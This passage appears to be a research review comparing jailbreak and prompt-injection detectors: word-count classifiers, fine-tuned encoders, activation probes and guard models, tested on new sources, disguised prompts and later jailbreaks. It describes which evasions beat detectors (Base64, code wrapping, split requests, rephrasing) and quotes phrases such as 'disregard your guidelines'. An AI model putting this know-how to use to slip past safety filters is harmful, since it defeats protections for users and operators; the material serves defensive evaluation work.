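Confident errors are a serious problem for a cascade, which saves money by sending only uncertain cases to an expensive model. The team's cascade, GuardChain, starts with a filter of handwritten patterns. LightGBM then gives each remaining prompt a score $s$ between 0 and 1. GuardChain blocks the prompt if $s$ is above 0.65, allows it if $s$ is below 0.35, and passes it to Mamba otherwise. Apart from attacks that the pattern filter blocks, recall therefore has a ceiling that no improvement to Mamba can raise:

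$$\text{recall}\le 1-\Pr(s<0.35\mid\text{attack}).$$

The stages of GuardChain before Mamba missed 2,307 of the 3,196 held-out attacks, or 72.2%. Majhi and colleagues describe all of these as errors too confident to escalate. But by their own counts, Mamba received and caught 397 of them, so at most 1,910, or 60% of the attacks, were confident misses. That is still too many for the design to work. GuardChain caught 40% of the attacks with about half the computation needed to run Mamba on every prompt. Running Mamba on every prompt would have caught 97.5%, though with 42 false alarms instead of 7.

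Widening the uncertain band from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of 0.5 helped a little, raising F1 on the held-out sources from 0.478 to 0.573. A band wide enough to include the confident errors would send a large part of the traffic to Mamba and lose much of the saving. Majhi and colleagues suggest escalating prompts that contain many unknown terms, at least for disguised text, but did not test this.

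GuardChain didn't help on familiar sources either, where its F1 of 0.911 was lower than that of LightGBM or Mamba alone. Nearly all of the loss appeared when the pattern filter was added, since the filter and LightGBM together scored 0.909.

### Plain requests in place of jailbreaks

The four training sources consist largely of jailbreak templates and scripts, including output from the attack generator GPT-Fuzzer and the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected. The five held-out sources (RedTeam-2K, AdvBench, JBB-Behaviors, HarmBench and StrongReject) consist mostly of plain harmful requests. A classifier trained to recognise role-play scripts was therefore tested mostly on requests without them. Because the type of prompt to be detected changed along with the source, a low score may mean only that a jailbreak detector does not also work as a filter for harmful content.

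Ready-made detectors are good evidence for this because nobody retrained them between tests. Protect AI's injection detector caught 61% of attacks on the random split but only about 0.2% on the held-out sources, judging by its F1 of 0.004 there. WildGuard, a guard model trained to recognise harmful prompts as well as jailbreaks, caught 80% on the random split and 83% on the held-out sources. The held-out attacks were therefore much harder for the injection detector to catch, but not harder in general.

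The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of zero in all three tests. Majhi and colleagues say this is because its categories of harmful content do not cover attempts to override instructions. That cannot explain the result on the held-out sources, whose plain requests are what Llama Guard is designed to catch. Fomin found that the 8-billion-parameter version caught 97% of such requests, so a fault in the test set-up seems more likely.

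With all nine sources in training, Gemma's F1 on the same five sources rises from 0.795 to 0.997, and DeBERTa's from 0.645 to 0.969. An appendix gives LightGBM's F1 as 0.991, apparently after the same change. These scores don't measure performance on new data, because a random 70% of all prompts went into training and many of the test prompts must have been among them. But they show that word counts can separate these requests from the benign prompts if the training data include labelled examples.

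Mamba's 0.981 probably belongs with these higher figures. Majhi and colleagues trained one version of Mamba on jailbreaks and disguised text and used it in all three tests. Its training data seems likely to have come from the random split, which would mean it had already been trained on examples from the five "held-out" sources. A change of training data alone raised DeBERTa's score by 32 points, so training data may also explain Mamba's result, which Majhi and colleagues attribute to the model's ability to capture an attack's meaning.

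That leaves DeBERTa and Gemma as the fair comparison, assuming that their lower scores come from training on the same four sources as the word-count classifiers. Under the same change of target, DeBERTa caught 48% of attacks and Gemma 67%, compared with 27% for the best word-count classifier. Pretraining probably helped, but how much is unclear because both models also raised more false alarms.

### Who trained on disguised text

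LightGBM beat Gemma by 26 points on disguised text, which is the study's most surprising result. This may be because many character sequences stay intact when a program alters a few letters, whereas a language model's tokeniser may split an altered word into pieces that were rare in the model's training data.

Training data offer a simpler explanation. LightGBM's F1 on disguised prompts is 0.948 in the main results but 0.35 in two appendices, on what appears to be the same test. The most likely reason is that the LightGBM in the main results was trained on disguised prompts and the one in the appendices only on clean ones. The study's protocol describes training on clean text. If DeBERTa and Gemma followed it, the comparable scores are 0.35 for LightGBM and 0.69 for Gemma, so LightGBM trails Gemma by 34 points instead of leading.

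Mamba supports this reading. Its training included disguised text, and it scored 0.927, close to the word-count classifiers.

Regardless of how they compared with LightGBM, neither DeBERTa nor Gemma was usable on disguised text, because both had a lower F1 than flagging every prompt would. Gemma missed 44% of the attacks, while DeBERTa flagged about three-quarters of the benign prompts. An operator can automatically generate disguised copies of training data and use them to train either type of detector on known disguises. Majhi and colleagues did not test a disguise that was missing from every detector's training data.

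### New jailbreak types from a familiar collection

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) kept the source the same and changed the type of jailbreak. They used 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts from Shen and colleagues, plus 78 jailbreaks from another collection. Only some of the jailbreaks had type labels, so they trained BERT classifiers on these to label the rest, with an accuracy above 80% for each type. Then, for each type, they trained a BERT detector on data that excluded that type and tested it on the excluded jailbreaks.

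| Type missing from training | Recall of fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|
| Character role-play | 96% |
| "Superior model" | 100% |
| "Sudo mode" (claims of administrator access) | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

The AUC was at least 0.99 for every type left out of training. These figures are far better than DeBERTa's 48% recall on new sources, but the test was much easier. Three of the five types belong to one broader group, privilege escalation, so when one of them was left out, closely related types remained in the training data. A prompt could also have several labels, and errors in the machine-made labels may have left examples of the missing type in the training data. Ethical appeal, which Hawkins and colleagues consider the most distinct type, had the lowest recall, and they had only ten labelled examples of it. The ordinary prompts came from the same collection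 throughout, so the detector was never tested on an unfamiliar style of benign text.

Whether word counts would have done as well is unknown, because Hawkins and colleagues ran the missing-type test only on BERT. They chose BERT for its results on random splits, where it had an AUC of 0.997 and LightGBM on TF-IDF features had 0.987. Majhi and colleagues' results show that random splits are a poor basis for this choice, because their classifiers had nearly equal scores on a random split and very different scores on new sources. Even on the random splits, BERT needed fine-tuning to outperform TF-IDF. Logistic regression on BERT's features without fine-tuning had an AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.954 on TF-IDF features.

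### Two studies of prompt injection

Two more studies compare TF-IDF classifiers with encoders trained on the same data. Both are mainly about prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, but one includes a test that separates a change of source from a change of target.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) trained detectors on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a set of injections. One test combined 384 harmful requests from HarmBench with 384 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The training data already included plain harmful requests, so the test mostly changed where the prompts came from rather than what the detectors had to find. The TF-IDF classifier still did badly, with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression on text embeddings and 0.85 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa. At a threshold that flagged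 5% of benign prompts, the TF-IDF classifier caught 28% of the attacks and DeBERTa caught 52%.

This is better evidence of a real weakness in word counts than Majhi and colleagues' held-out test. But 694 prompts are very few for a method that must learn every word from labelled examples. The TF-IDF classifier already trailed DeBERTa on familiar data, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.99, and more training data might narrow both gaps.

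The ranking changed in a test of 339 injections and 339 benign prompts chosen for their suspicious wording. TF-IDF had the best macro-F1 (0.81), the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign prompts. At a 5% false positive rate, DeBERTa caught 60% of attacks on average and TF-IDF caught 54%, but DeBERTa's recall had a standard deviation of 37 points across the three training splits. When Akinrele and Gowda added handwritten flags for phrases typical of attacks, such as requests to disregard rules, TF-IDF's recall at the same false positive rate fell from 54% to 5%. The benign prompts contained many of the same phrases.

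*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, has much more training data, with 27,093 prompts. Shire and Kim kept all paraphrases of a prompt on the same side of the split. Their "hard benign" prompts discuss security, system prompts or similar subjects without attempting an attack. The team took some of these from public collections and commissioned or wrote the rest to resemble attacks.

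| Test | TF-IDF with logistic regression | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, familiar data | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| Recall, disguised attacks | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| F1, medical, legal, financial and code prompts | 0.951 | 0.889 | 0.960 |
| False positives, hard benign prompts from public collections | 46% | 46% | 31% |
| False positives, hard benign prompts written for the benchmark | 33% | 48% | 48% |

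The disguises in this test also occur in all three detectors' training data, and word counts have no advantage here. This is consistent with LightGBM's lead over Gemma having come from its training data, although these disguises may be milder than Majhi and colleagues' random alterations.

TF-IDF also performed well on the new subject areas. On code, it caught 92% of injections, compared with 44% for DistilBERT. Word counts may detect injections better than plain harmful requests because phrases such as "disregard your guidelines" recur across topics. The same phrases cause the false alarms. Shire and Kim found "disregard", "guidelines" and "system" among the words that pushed TF-IDF scores most strongly towards an attack. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking got an attack probability of 0.85.

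No threshold solved this problem for any of the three classifiers. Shire and Kim looked for thresholds that kept F1 on familiar data at 0.95 or above while flagging as few of the public hard benign prompts as possible. The lowest false positive rates were 24% for TF-IDF, 28% for DistilBERT and 23% for DeBERTa, so the more complex models offered almost no improvement on this measure. The training data may be part of the cause, since GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased all of its benign prompts and real users write differently. But unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation, because TF-IDF flagged none of the 250 benign medical questions, which came from an outside collection.

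Shire and Kim then added 419 hard benign prompts to the encoders' training data. DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the benchmark but stayed at 31% on those from public collections. Varying the number of added prompts from 100 to 419 did not consistently change the rate on the public prompts. The added prompts resembled the ones written for the benchmark, so a developer who tested only on that group would have concluded that the problem was solved.

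## Controlled experiments on what detectors learn

TF-IDF classifiers flag harmless prompts that share words with attacks, and activation probes may do the same. A test score alone cannot show which features of a prompt a detector relies on, but researchers can investigate this by changing only one property of the prompt and checking whether the detector's output changes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* with probes trained to detect plain harmful requests. They conclude that the probes learned sentence patterns and alarming words instead of harmfulness. The experiments show that the probes depend heavily on wording, but are much weaker evidence that probes are no better than word counts or that the problem is inherent to probing.

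### Probes outside their training data

Wang and colleagues trained SVM probes on the last-layer activations at the last token of each prompt, using seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They first trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset and tested it on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Accuracy was above 98% in every case.

For the second test, they trained the probes on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on three other datasets. Accuracy was between 0% and 30.5% on HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% on AdvBench. Both datasets contain only harmful requests, so these figures are recall. The probes wrongly flagged 4.8% to 20.8% of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

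Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. A detector with any useful ranking should do the opposite at almost any threshold, so a strict threshold would not explain this result. The probes might instead have learned to tell questions from commands. Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of commands, ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, and Dolly contains many questions too. A probe that had learned this distinction would do very well on its training sources, miss most of HarmBench and flag some of Dolly. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits one of their side experiments, in which probes on a model's first layer were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data. At that layer, the model has done little to combine words into meaning.

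### Harmless content in the same sentences

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and a benign dataset, then tested the probes on the cleaned prompts.

The correct label for a cleaned prompt is "benign", so low accuracy means many false alarms. The paper's wording is inconsistent on this point. In one passage, Wang and colleagues expect a probe that has learned to detect harmfulness to do much worse on cleaned prompts, which would be true only if the correct label were still "malicious". In that case, low accuracy would be a good result, because it would mean the probes had stopped flagging prompts once the harm was removed. The rest of the study makes sense only with "benign"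 as the correct label.

The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase these prompts. "How to make a bread" might become "Describe the steps for baking bread". The false alarm rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The table shows the share of prompts flagged by the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

| Wording | Harmful content | Harmless content |
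|---|---|---|
| Original sentence form | about 99% ("How to make a bomb") | 79.4% ("How to make a bread") |
| Paraphrased | not tested | 4.0% ("Describe the steps for baking bread") |

The right-hand column shows that wording matters a lot. The top row shows that content matters too, because replacing only the harmful words changed the verdict on about a fifth of the prompts. The missing cell, paraphrased harmful requests, is the most important one for a guardrail. If the probe still flagged these requests, it would be detecting harmful content as well as the dataset's phrasing. Otherwise, people could evade it by rephrasing their requests. The low recall on HarmBench and AdvBench in the earlier test makes this failure more likely, but those datasets differ from the training data in more than phrasing.

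Wang and colleagues probably also tested on close copies of training prompts, which would exaggerate the false alarms. MaliciousInstruct has 100 prompts, and the accuracies on its cleaned version include 11%, 17% and 37%. A held-back fifth would contain 20 prompts, so its accuracies could only be multiples of 5%. The test therefore seems to have used all 100, including cleaned versions of prompts that the probe had been trained to label "malicious". A probe that had partly memorised "How to make a bomb" could flag the nearly identical "How to make a bread".

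The last of the three controlled experiments used the safe prompts in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them, which Wang and colleagues attribute to trigger words like "kill". However, many of these prompts also have the "how to" form, so the test does not separate the effect of the words from that of the sentence pattern. Wang and colleagues also didn't report results on XSTest's unsafe prompts, so it is unclear whether the probes gave "How can I kill a person?" a higher score than the safe prompts.

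*The Illusion of Intent*, a study presented at ICML 2026, reports an even larger effect from removing words. Without the most predictive words, the AUC of probes on several models fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no useful information would have an AUC of about 0.5, so removing the words probably also made the harmful prompts look more benign to the probes than ordinary benign text. This confirms that the probes relied on vocabulary, but an edit that affects harmful and benign prompts so unevenly understates what else they had learned.

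### Equal scores and equal mechanisms

The claim that probes are no better than word counts rests on a comparison with naive Bayes. This classifier multiplies the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. If $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in a prompt, the odds that the prompt is malicious ($M$) rather than benign ($B$) are

$$\frac{P(M\mid\text{prompt})}{P(B\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{P(M)}{P(B)}\prod_w\left(\frac{P(w\mid M)}{P(w\mid B)}\right)^{n_w}.$$

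Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts. "How" and "to" are each twice as common in the malicious ones, "bomb" is 30 times as common, and "make" and "a" are equally common in both. The odds that "How to make a bomb" is malicious are then $2\times2\times30=120$ to 1. If "bread" is half as common in malicious prompts as in benign ones, the odds for "How to make a bread" are still 2 to 1, so the classifier flags it. Without "how" and "to", the odds would fall to 1 to 2 and the prompt would pass.

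Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on single words, word pairs and word triples, using the same data splits as the probes. With single words and pairs, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. They take this as a sign that the probes may also rely on surface patterns.

But near-perfect scores on an easy test reveal little about how two detectors work. If each is 97% accurate, they can disagree on at most 6% of the prompts, whatever they have learned. Suppose every harmful training prompt begins with "how to" and mentions a weapon, and no benign prompt does either. One detector could flag prompts that begin with "how to", the other could flag prompts that mention a weapon, and both would have perfect scores. They would still disagree about "How to make bread" and "Give me a bomb recipe".

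To find out whether probes and word counts work alike, researchers need to test both on prompts whose form doesn't match their content. Wang and colleagues report naive Bayes results only on in-distribution data. They did not test it on the cleaned and paraphrased prompts, on XSTest, or on HarmBench after training on other data. Their study therefore doesn't show that word counts match probes under distribution shift. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, overstates the result by writing that Wang and colleagues found both methods failing on new distributions.

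Tsatsos made the missing comparison on XSTest, training probes on four models that had not been tuned to follow instructions. In each round, he held out one type of safe prompt together with the unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. The probes had an AUC between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best text-only classifier, a logistic regression on short character sequences, had 0.73. The probes scored higher in every round on all four models, so they were using more than alarming words.

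The probes' lead over the text-only classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a benchmark with 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.64, and the four probes had 0.67, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.84. Both kinds of detector were trained on only 450 prompts, all from XSTest. With more training data, the text-only classifier might narrow the gap on both tests.

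Outside safety, *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On the ordinary test set, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B got all the labels right for 94% of requests, compared with 83% for a classifier based on word counts. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe scored 60% and the classifier 39%. The probe's lead grew from 11 to 21 points, although its own accuracy fell by about a third. Similar scores on an ordinary test set can therefore hide a real difference between detectors, and a detector can rely partly on wording while still doing more than counting words.

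### Training data or activations

Wang and colleagues call superficial pattern-learning "inherent to the probing paradigm". To support this, they replaced the SVM with a logistic regression and a small neural network, tried earlier layers, and compared models before and after instruction tuning. The failures persisted. But they trained every probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with no hard benign examples. Harm and sentence form both separate those training prompts, so training does not favour harm over sentence form, even in a classifier capable of recognising harm.

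Fomin trained probes on many datasets, and they lost only 8 to 16.5 AUC points on unseen sources. A loss in AUC is not directly comparable with a fall in accuracy, but Fomin's probes also caught far more of AdvBench and HarmBench than Wang and colleagues' probes did. Training on a variety of sources makes each source's style a less reliable clue to the label. The results don't carry over directly to production probes, whose developers train them on richer data.

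Studies that changed the training examples provide more direct evidence. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reports that changing the training sets cut a probe's false positive rate from 80–100% to near zero. In a pilot for *The Illusion of Intent*, training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary made probes more robust on other such pairs. Neither result shows that the improvement extends to unfamiliar kinds of benign prompt. The hard benign examples that Shire and Kim added to DeBERTa's training data helped only with similar prompts.

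The composition of the data may matter more than the amount. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, in each of 12 models, 100 labelled examples per class were enough to find a direction in the activations that separated harmful from harmless prompts on three held-out benchmarks. This is evidence that activations contain something that generalises. The direction may not represent harmfulness itself, because other properties could separate the same prompts.

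Tsatsos also found that training on hard benign examples did not eliminate false positives. Probes trained on XSTest, which contains many such examples, flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts at a threshold where they caught 59% to 81% of the toxic ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so a test with only everyday benign prompts would mostly miss the problem. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm.

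Another possibility is that the model has the relevant information, but not at the point the probe reads from. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether prompts were malicious, the models were right for at least 96.5% of HarmBench and AdvBench prompts and nearly all Alpaca and Dolly prompts. The test did not include the cleaned prompts or XSTest, so wording may also mislead the models. But they clearly had information that the probes did not use.

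*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) combined the two approaches by appending to each prompt a short instruction to classify it and taking the activations at the end of that instruction. Under LODO, the AUC on HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91 on Llama-3.1-8B, and the average over nine datasets rose by 3.8 points. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised the average by almost as much, 3.6 points, so the gain did not come from the words "malicious" and "benign". On Qwen3.5-9B, where the original probe already did well, naming the real classes added only 0.6 points. Because the training prompts stayed the same, some of a probe's errors must come from how it extracts information from the model. David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probes detect harmfulness itself.

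Like probes, fine-tuned models can rely on wording. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examines language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection and reports that they often respond to text that merely resembles an attack. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so giving a detector more freedom to learn does not remove the problem if the shortcut still works on the training data.

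### A word-count detector for jailbroken replies

Researchers can inspect what a linear word-count classifier has learned by listing the terms with the largest weights. Luo and Gowda (2026) did this for a logistic regression on TF-IDF features in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*. Their detector tries to recognise successful jailbreaks from the model's reply instead of the user's prompt.

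None of the 50 terms that pointed most strongly to a successful jailbreak referred to harm. Sixteen were phrases typical of instructions, such as "start by", "here are" and "you should". The terms pointing the other way included "unfortunately" and "can not", which are common in refusals, but also "references" and "url_0", apparently left over from data processing. One refusal scored high because it then offered help with the words "here are some resources". Harmful replies written as a story or description tended to score low.

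The labels may have encouraged this. Luo and Gowda labelled the replies with automatic rules rather than human judges, and one rule looked for harmful or instruction-like content. Even a detector that reproduced these labels perfectly would learn instructional style, so the weights may reflect the labelling rule as much as TF-IDF.

The detector was also weak, with an AUC of 0.70 on replies from distilgpt2, a small and poorly safeguarded model. Only 3 of the 16 successful jailbreaks in that test contained any of four typical instructional phrases, as did 1 of the 4 on a Gemma model. Those phrases therefore cannot account for most successful jailbreaks, and with so few positive examples, the detector's weights could change considerably in another sample.

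Luo and Gowda examined a classifier's weights directly, whereas Wang and colleagues inferred what their probes had learned from changes in the probes' outputs. Both found a dependence on instructional phrasing, but Wang and colleagues found it in requests and Luo and Gowda found it in replies. A prompt detector cannot use the style of a reply that the model has not yet written, so Luo and Gowda's weights are not evidence that word-count classifiers and probes use the same cues in prompts. Someone could test that by training both on the same requests and comparing their outputs on "How to make a bread".

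## Detection of later and newly written jailbreaks

A guardrail's developers may have trained it on a public test set, but not on jailbreaks written after its training. Four studies tested detectors on later jailbreaks, newly written ones or unfamiliar types. None included a word-count classifier, but two retrained small language models and compared them with larger ones.

### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

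For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a log of real conversations with a chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from the 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection. Piet's team found those labels too inaccurate for training a detector. Many of the prompts it discarded were role-play stories with a single purpose, while the team wanted templates that work with any harmful request.

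The team simulated the other 3,000 jailbreaks using archived copies of the JailbreakChat website, which show how many votes each of 76 templates had over time. For each day, the team drew ten templates at random, favouring either those with the most votes (as novices might) or those gaining votes fastest (as experienced users might), and put a different harmful request into each. The dates therefore reflect how popular templates were on the website, not recorded attacks on a chatbot. Each template appears about 40 times on average.

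The main detector was Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters that the team fine-tuned to classify prompts. With training on the first month only, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. The team then tried retraining it on its own labels:

1. Train the detector on the first month, with human labels.
2. Let it label all of the next week's prompts.
3. Add those prompts and labels to the training data and retrain.
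4. Repeat every week, with nobody checking the labels.

| Training | Jailbreaks missed at 1% FPR | Jailbreaks missed at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly retraining on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly retraining on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-labelling worked because the templates changed slowly. If a new template shares enough wording with an old one, the detector flags it and then learns the rest of its wording, which may help with the next template. But the detector needs enough human labels to start with. With only one week of them, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than the same detector without retraining.

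It also failed on attacks that looked completely different, catching 9% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of GCG prompts. For such cases, Piet and colleagues designed a monitor that acts when the chatbot gives a harmful reply. The monitor replaces the harmful request in the user's prompt with ten others and checks whether the chatbot answers those too. Without training, it caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG prompts.

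The very low miss rates are probably optimistic. Once a detector has learned a template, it should easily recognise later copies with a different request, so these averages are weak evidence of how well it detects a template when it first appears. Nearly all the attacks also come from different sources than the benign prompts, so a detector can use style to tell them apart. A false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 20 benign prompts, so a few wrong labels could shift the threshold.

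### Whether updating matters more than size

Piet and colleagues also retrained two detectors that need less compute. One was TinyLlama, which is about a third the size of the main model. The other was a classifier, similar to an activation probe, on top of a frozen Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | First month only | Own labels | Human labels |
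|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| TinyLlama, fine-tuned | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Classifier on frozen Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| Prompt Guard (86 million parameters) | 13.1% | – | – |

With fresh human labels every week, model size hardly mattered, and TinyLlama did better than a larger model without updates. Without those labels, the large fine-tuned model did far better, and self-labelling made the frozen model's classifier worse. Updating can therefore matter more than size, but only with correct labels. Piet and colleagues consider labelling every prompt prohibitively expensive, but did not test labelling a small random sample.

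Word-count classifiers take little compute to retrain, but labelling the data takes most of the effort here. Self-labelling could also be risky, because the jailbreaks that Majhi and colleagues found were confidently misclassified would enter the training data as benign examples. The Prompt Guard result doesn't show how well a small encoder would do if trained on these data, because the team used it as shipped.

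### New prompts for ten guardrails

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model from Alibaba, was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy was only 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that the model was trained on public benchmarks, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove this.

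Accuracy is misleading here because the two sets contain very different shares of benign prompts. According to Young's category counts, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A detector that never flagged anything would be 38% accurate on the public prompts and 7% accurate on the new ones, a gap of about 32 points with no change in its behaviour. For a detector that flagged everything, accuracy would rise from 62% to 93%, beating all ten guardrails on the new prompts.

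The last two columns of the table show recall estimated from the published accuracies. The ranges for the new prompts allow for any number of errors on the 10 benign ones.

| Guardrail, by size of gap | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Gap (points) | Recall, public (calculated) | Recall, new (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | about 50% | 46–53% |
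| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | about 59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | about 22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | about 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | about 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | about 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | about 49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | about 84% | 37–44% |
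| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | about 90% | 29–36% |

The ranking omits the tenth guardrail, a community version of Llama Guard that caught only 4.5% of attacks overall.

Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 caught a far smaller share of the new attacks than of the public ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall barely changed because it was already missing nearly four in five public attacks. A small gap also isn't a sign of a good guardrail. Granite Guardian 3.3 has a much larger gap than version 3.2, yet the two caught roughly the same share of the new attacks.

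Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points because there are only 145 new prompts. That is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's fall, but large enough to leave the ranking of several guardrails on the new prompts uncertain. Just over half of the prompts present a request as academic research or corporate security work, so they are not a varied sample of new attacks.

Many of the new prompts are mild, which may matter more than their being new. In one, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Another asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and Young apparently counts allowing it as an error. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guardrail built to block harmful content could reasonably allow both prompts. Measuring the effect of newness alone would require new prompts that match the public ones in severity and style.

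Young did not test a simple baseline, and the smallest guardrail tested has a billion parameters. Several large guardrails do badly on the new prompts, but simple detectors would not necessarily do better. A word-count classifier trained on public jailbreaks might do even worse, because the new prompts largely avoid openly harmful words.

Simple classifiers output only a score, so they would avoid one problem that Young found. Nemotron answered the prompt as a chatbot would, instead of giving a verdict, in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did so in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained the harmful content that the guardrail should have blocked.

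### The same requests in unfamiliar forms

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised each of 100 harmful requests in three ways. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 72% of the plain requests. When the requests were disguised, it caught 50% with SmartGPT, which splits a request into pieces for the model to join, 20% with Code Chameleon, which hides it in program code, and 12% with Base64, which encodes it as a string of letters and digits.

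This drop cannot be due to milder requests, so it is better evidence of a weakness than the gaps in Young's study. However, all three methods were already public, so it is evidence about unfamiliar attack types rather than later ones. The test also measures only evasion.

The team's detector, AdaptiveGuard, is a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's activations to the average for safe training prompts and the average for unsafe ones. If the smaller distance exceeds 99% of those in the training data, AdaptiveGuard treats the prompt as a possible new attack and trains on it using LoRA, which updates only small added matrices.

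In a test with ten attack types, AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of the disguised prompts as unusual. It then reached its best recall on an attack type after a median of two single-prompt updates, compared with four for Llama Guard using the same update method. Each update took 0.6 seconds for AdaptiveGuard and 2.0 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. These results support using a small model that an operator can update quickly, though AdaptiveGuard had an advantage because its developers had already trained it to detect unusual prompts using 17,176 other jailbreaks.

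The test doesn't measure how many false alarms the updates cause. Every prompt used for updating was an attack, so a detector could reach perfect recall by learning to flag everything. Yang and colleagues checked for forgetting on 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts, where AdaptiveGuard kept an F1 of 0.85 and Llama Guard had 0.80. Flagging all of these prompts would also give 0.80, and AdaptiveGuard's 0.85 is possible with a false positive rate of up to about 70%.

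Yang and colleagues did not test unusual but harmless prompts either. One of the ten attack types translates requests into Zulu, so a detector updated this way might start blocking ordinary users who write in Zulu unless someone checks the flagged prompts.

### Noticing that a new type of attack has arrived

A guardrail judges one prompt at a time, but a series of prompts may reveal a new attack method sooner. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, designed an alarm for this. They keep a set of calibration prompts from each known source, meaning an attack method used against a particular model. For each incoming attack, they measure how far the model's activations are from those typical of each source. If source $k$ has $n_k$ calibration prompts, the conformal p-value of a new prompt $x$ is

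$$p_k(x)=\frac{1+\#\{\text{calibration prompts at least as far from source }k\text{ as }x\}}{n_k+1}.$$

Suppose a source has 99 calibration prompts and only four are at least as far away as the new prompt. The p-value is then 0.05, so the prompt would be unusual for that source. One odd prompt proves little, so the alarm averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and uses the known source that fits them best:

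$$C_t=\min_k\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t}-\ln p_k(x_r).$$

If the prompts come from a known source, that source's average is about 1. In the main test, the alarm goes off when $C_t$ stays above 2.556 for three prompts in a row, which means the p-values are typically below about 0.08 even for the best-fitting source. A switch from one known attack to another should rarely trigger the alarm, because the new prompts soon fit the second source.

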